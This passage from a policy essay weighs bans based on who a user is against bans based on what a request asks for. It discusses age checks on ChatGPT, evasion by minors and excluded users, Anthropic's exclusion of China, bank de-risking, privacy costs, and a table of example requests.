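Evasion has different downsides for children. A 15-year-old who enters a false birth date on ChatGPT pays nothing, but she loses the teen protections. In Australia, the share of parents who didn't know that their child had used social media in the previous four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the law took effect. The rise appeared only among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12, and the survey can't show that the law caused it. Still, it is consistent with a plausible worry that children who break a rule hide what they are doing from the people who could help. Evasion does have a downside for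 these children, but the downside is that they are less safe, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

Some evaders also move to other services. *Age assurance for online sexual content* reports that British visits to some pornography sites fell by about 25% to 40% after age checks began, but the figures don't distinguish people who stopped from those who switched sites or used a VPN. Australian children used Pinterest more after the social media ban, while Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots.

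### Who pays for the rule

Such a ban burdens not only permitted users but also the harmless members of the banned category, who usually make up most of it.

Evasion makes mistaken bans on permitted users harder to justify, because it reduces the benefit of screening without reducing the number of mistakes. In the example of military intelligence officers, the screen flagged 568 innocent accounts for each officer it caught. If half the officers opened new accounts, it would flag 1,136 innocent accounts for each officer kept out. For minors on ChatGPT, the same evasion would raise the ratio from about one adult flagged for every two minors kept out to about one for one. OpenAI can accept that because the adults can clear themselves with a selfie.

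Harmless people in excluded countries lose more from the ban. A student in Chengdu who respects Anthropic's terms goes without Claude, while her classmate who ignores them gets it for a seventh of the price. Strong Chinese models reduce the loss for someone who only wants help with code, but not for a researcher who studies the American model itself. If she uses a relay, as the researchers in the CISPA audit's sample did, her results may describe a different model from the one she names.

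Sanctions have had the same effect on software developers. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran to comply with American law, and it restored full service in January 2021, after the US government granted a licence. Anthropic's exclusion of China is its own policy, so it could exempt students without anyone's permission. It would then have to verify that they were students, and it says that education accounts are especially popular with fraudsters.

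Banks face a high penalty for admitting the wrong customer and none for refusing the right one, so they often cut ties with a poor country altogether. South Sudan has had trouble getting international finance as a result. The order of 12 June 2026 gave Anthropic the same incentives, and the company shut out everyone. A duty to take reasonable steps, like the one in the Australian law, would have let it keep the models running while it worked on its checks. The harm a role ban does depends heavily on whether the law punishes the company for every banned user who gets through or only for failing to take reasonable steps.

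Everyone who has to show an ID loses some privacy. EFF has long opposed laws that require age checks, arguing that they make adults give up their anonymity to reach lawful material and shut out people without documents. It objects to mass identification more than to exclusion itself, since it also joined the call for Microsoft to suspend business tied to serious abuses, where the customer was already known. Meta would rather have Apple and Google supply the age signal, which would also spare Meta from checking ages itself.

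Anthropic and the security agencies would say that all this counts the wrong thing. Anthropic is concerned with the pressure that Beijing can put on a company, so it doesn't matter to its argument that the payroll clerk in Singapore is innocent. That argument is reasonable for companies but weaker for a student, who has little that a government could use. The NSA, CISA and the FBI complain mainly about copying on an industrial scale, which a provider can forbid for everyone. Lutnick's fear of military intelligence users is different because it concerns who benefits from the model, not what they type.

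### When rules on use are enough

Whether a use ban can replace a role ban depends on whether the same request would be acceptable from someone else.

| Request | Acceptable from someone else? | What a use ban does | What a role ban adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions for a chemical weapon | No | Blocks it for everyone | Almost nothing |
| Thousands of prompts to train a rival model | Rarely | Catches the pattern across accounts | A reason to refuse known labs in advance |
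| Payroll help for a Chinese-owned firm | Yes | Nothing | Excludes firms that are open about their owners |
| Summaries of intercepted messages | Yes, for an allied army | Very little | Lets the provider refuse a contract |
| Sexual role play | Yes, for an adult | Blocks it for adults too, or for nobody | Lets adults have it and keeps some minors out |

The argument for dropping role bans is strongest for weapons. A nerve agent is equally dangerous whether a permitted or a banned user makes it, and a provider that blocks the instructions for making one doesn't need to know who asked. Vetted specialists may need an exception, which an allowlist provides.

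Rules about content would not cover the requests of the payroll clerk or the intelligence analyst. A role ban usually wouldn't stop them either, because the provider usually can't recognise them. The ban can still determine whether the provider signs a contract with an army or a company that gives its real name. This benefit is modest, but it doesn't burden ordinary users, because the provider doesn't have to screen anyone else.

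Sexual role play is the hardest case because the harm depends on the user's age. A provider could write the rule as a use ban, such as "no sexual role play with minors", but it would still have to find out who is a minor. It can avoid determining users' ages only by banning sexual role play for everyone. OpenAI in effect did this when it shelved adult mode, which left adults who wanted the feature without it.

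A provider could instead offer the feature only to people who prove they are adults. Nobody else would have to prove their age, and a wrong guess about age would no longer matter much. Some teenagers would still get in on an older brother's account. The provider or its contractor would also hold a list of named adults who had asked for erotica, and the Discord breach shows that such files can leak.
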